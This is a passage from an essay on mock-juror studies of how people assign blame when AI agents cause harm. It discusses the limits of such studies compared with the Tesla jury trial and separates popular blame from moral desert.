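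They are much less useful for predicting a verdict. The jurors in the Tesla case heard about three weeks of evidence and had to agree with one another. In the mock-juror study, half of the participants finished in less than 49 minutes, and no participant had to defend their numbers to anyone else. Both studies also presented as settled fact things that lawyers would spend months disputing, such as whether a developer had skipped its tests. Discussion might correct a careless answer like the third participant's, or it might lead other jurors to adopt it.

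Online participants also do not see the defendant. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans finding that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of people who sued companies. Reading a paragraph about an invented company may provoke both reactions less strongly than seeing a grieving family and Tesla's lawyers in court.

Most lawsuits end before a jury decides them, but guesses about jurors still influence the outcome. Tesla refused to settle for $60 million, presumably because it expected to do better at trial. A company facing a claim over an AI agent might test its story on a few hundred people before deciding whether to settle. It would learn more from their responses than from the average ratings for Henry Brown.

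Neither study can show who deserves blame. Finding that 36% of people blame software can help judges decide what to explain to a jury, but it is not a reason to think that software can deserve resentment. Popular opinion matters more to legal fault, because jurors in negligence cases decide what a reasonable person would have done. If they agree that a reasonable user would not leave an agent alone overnight with a bank password, courts can hold users to that standard. But their agreement cannot make a user deserve blame for failing to prevent something he could not have known about.
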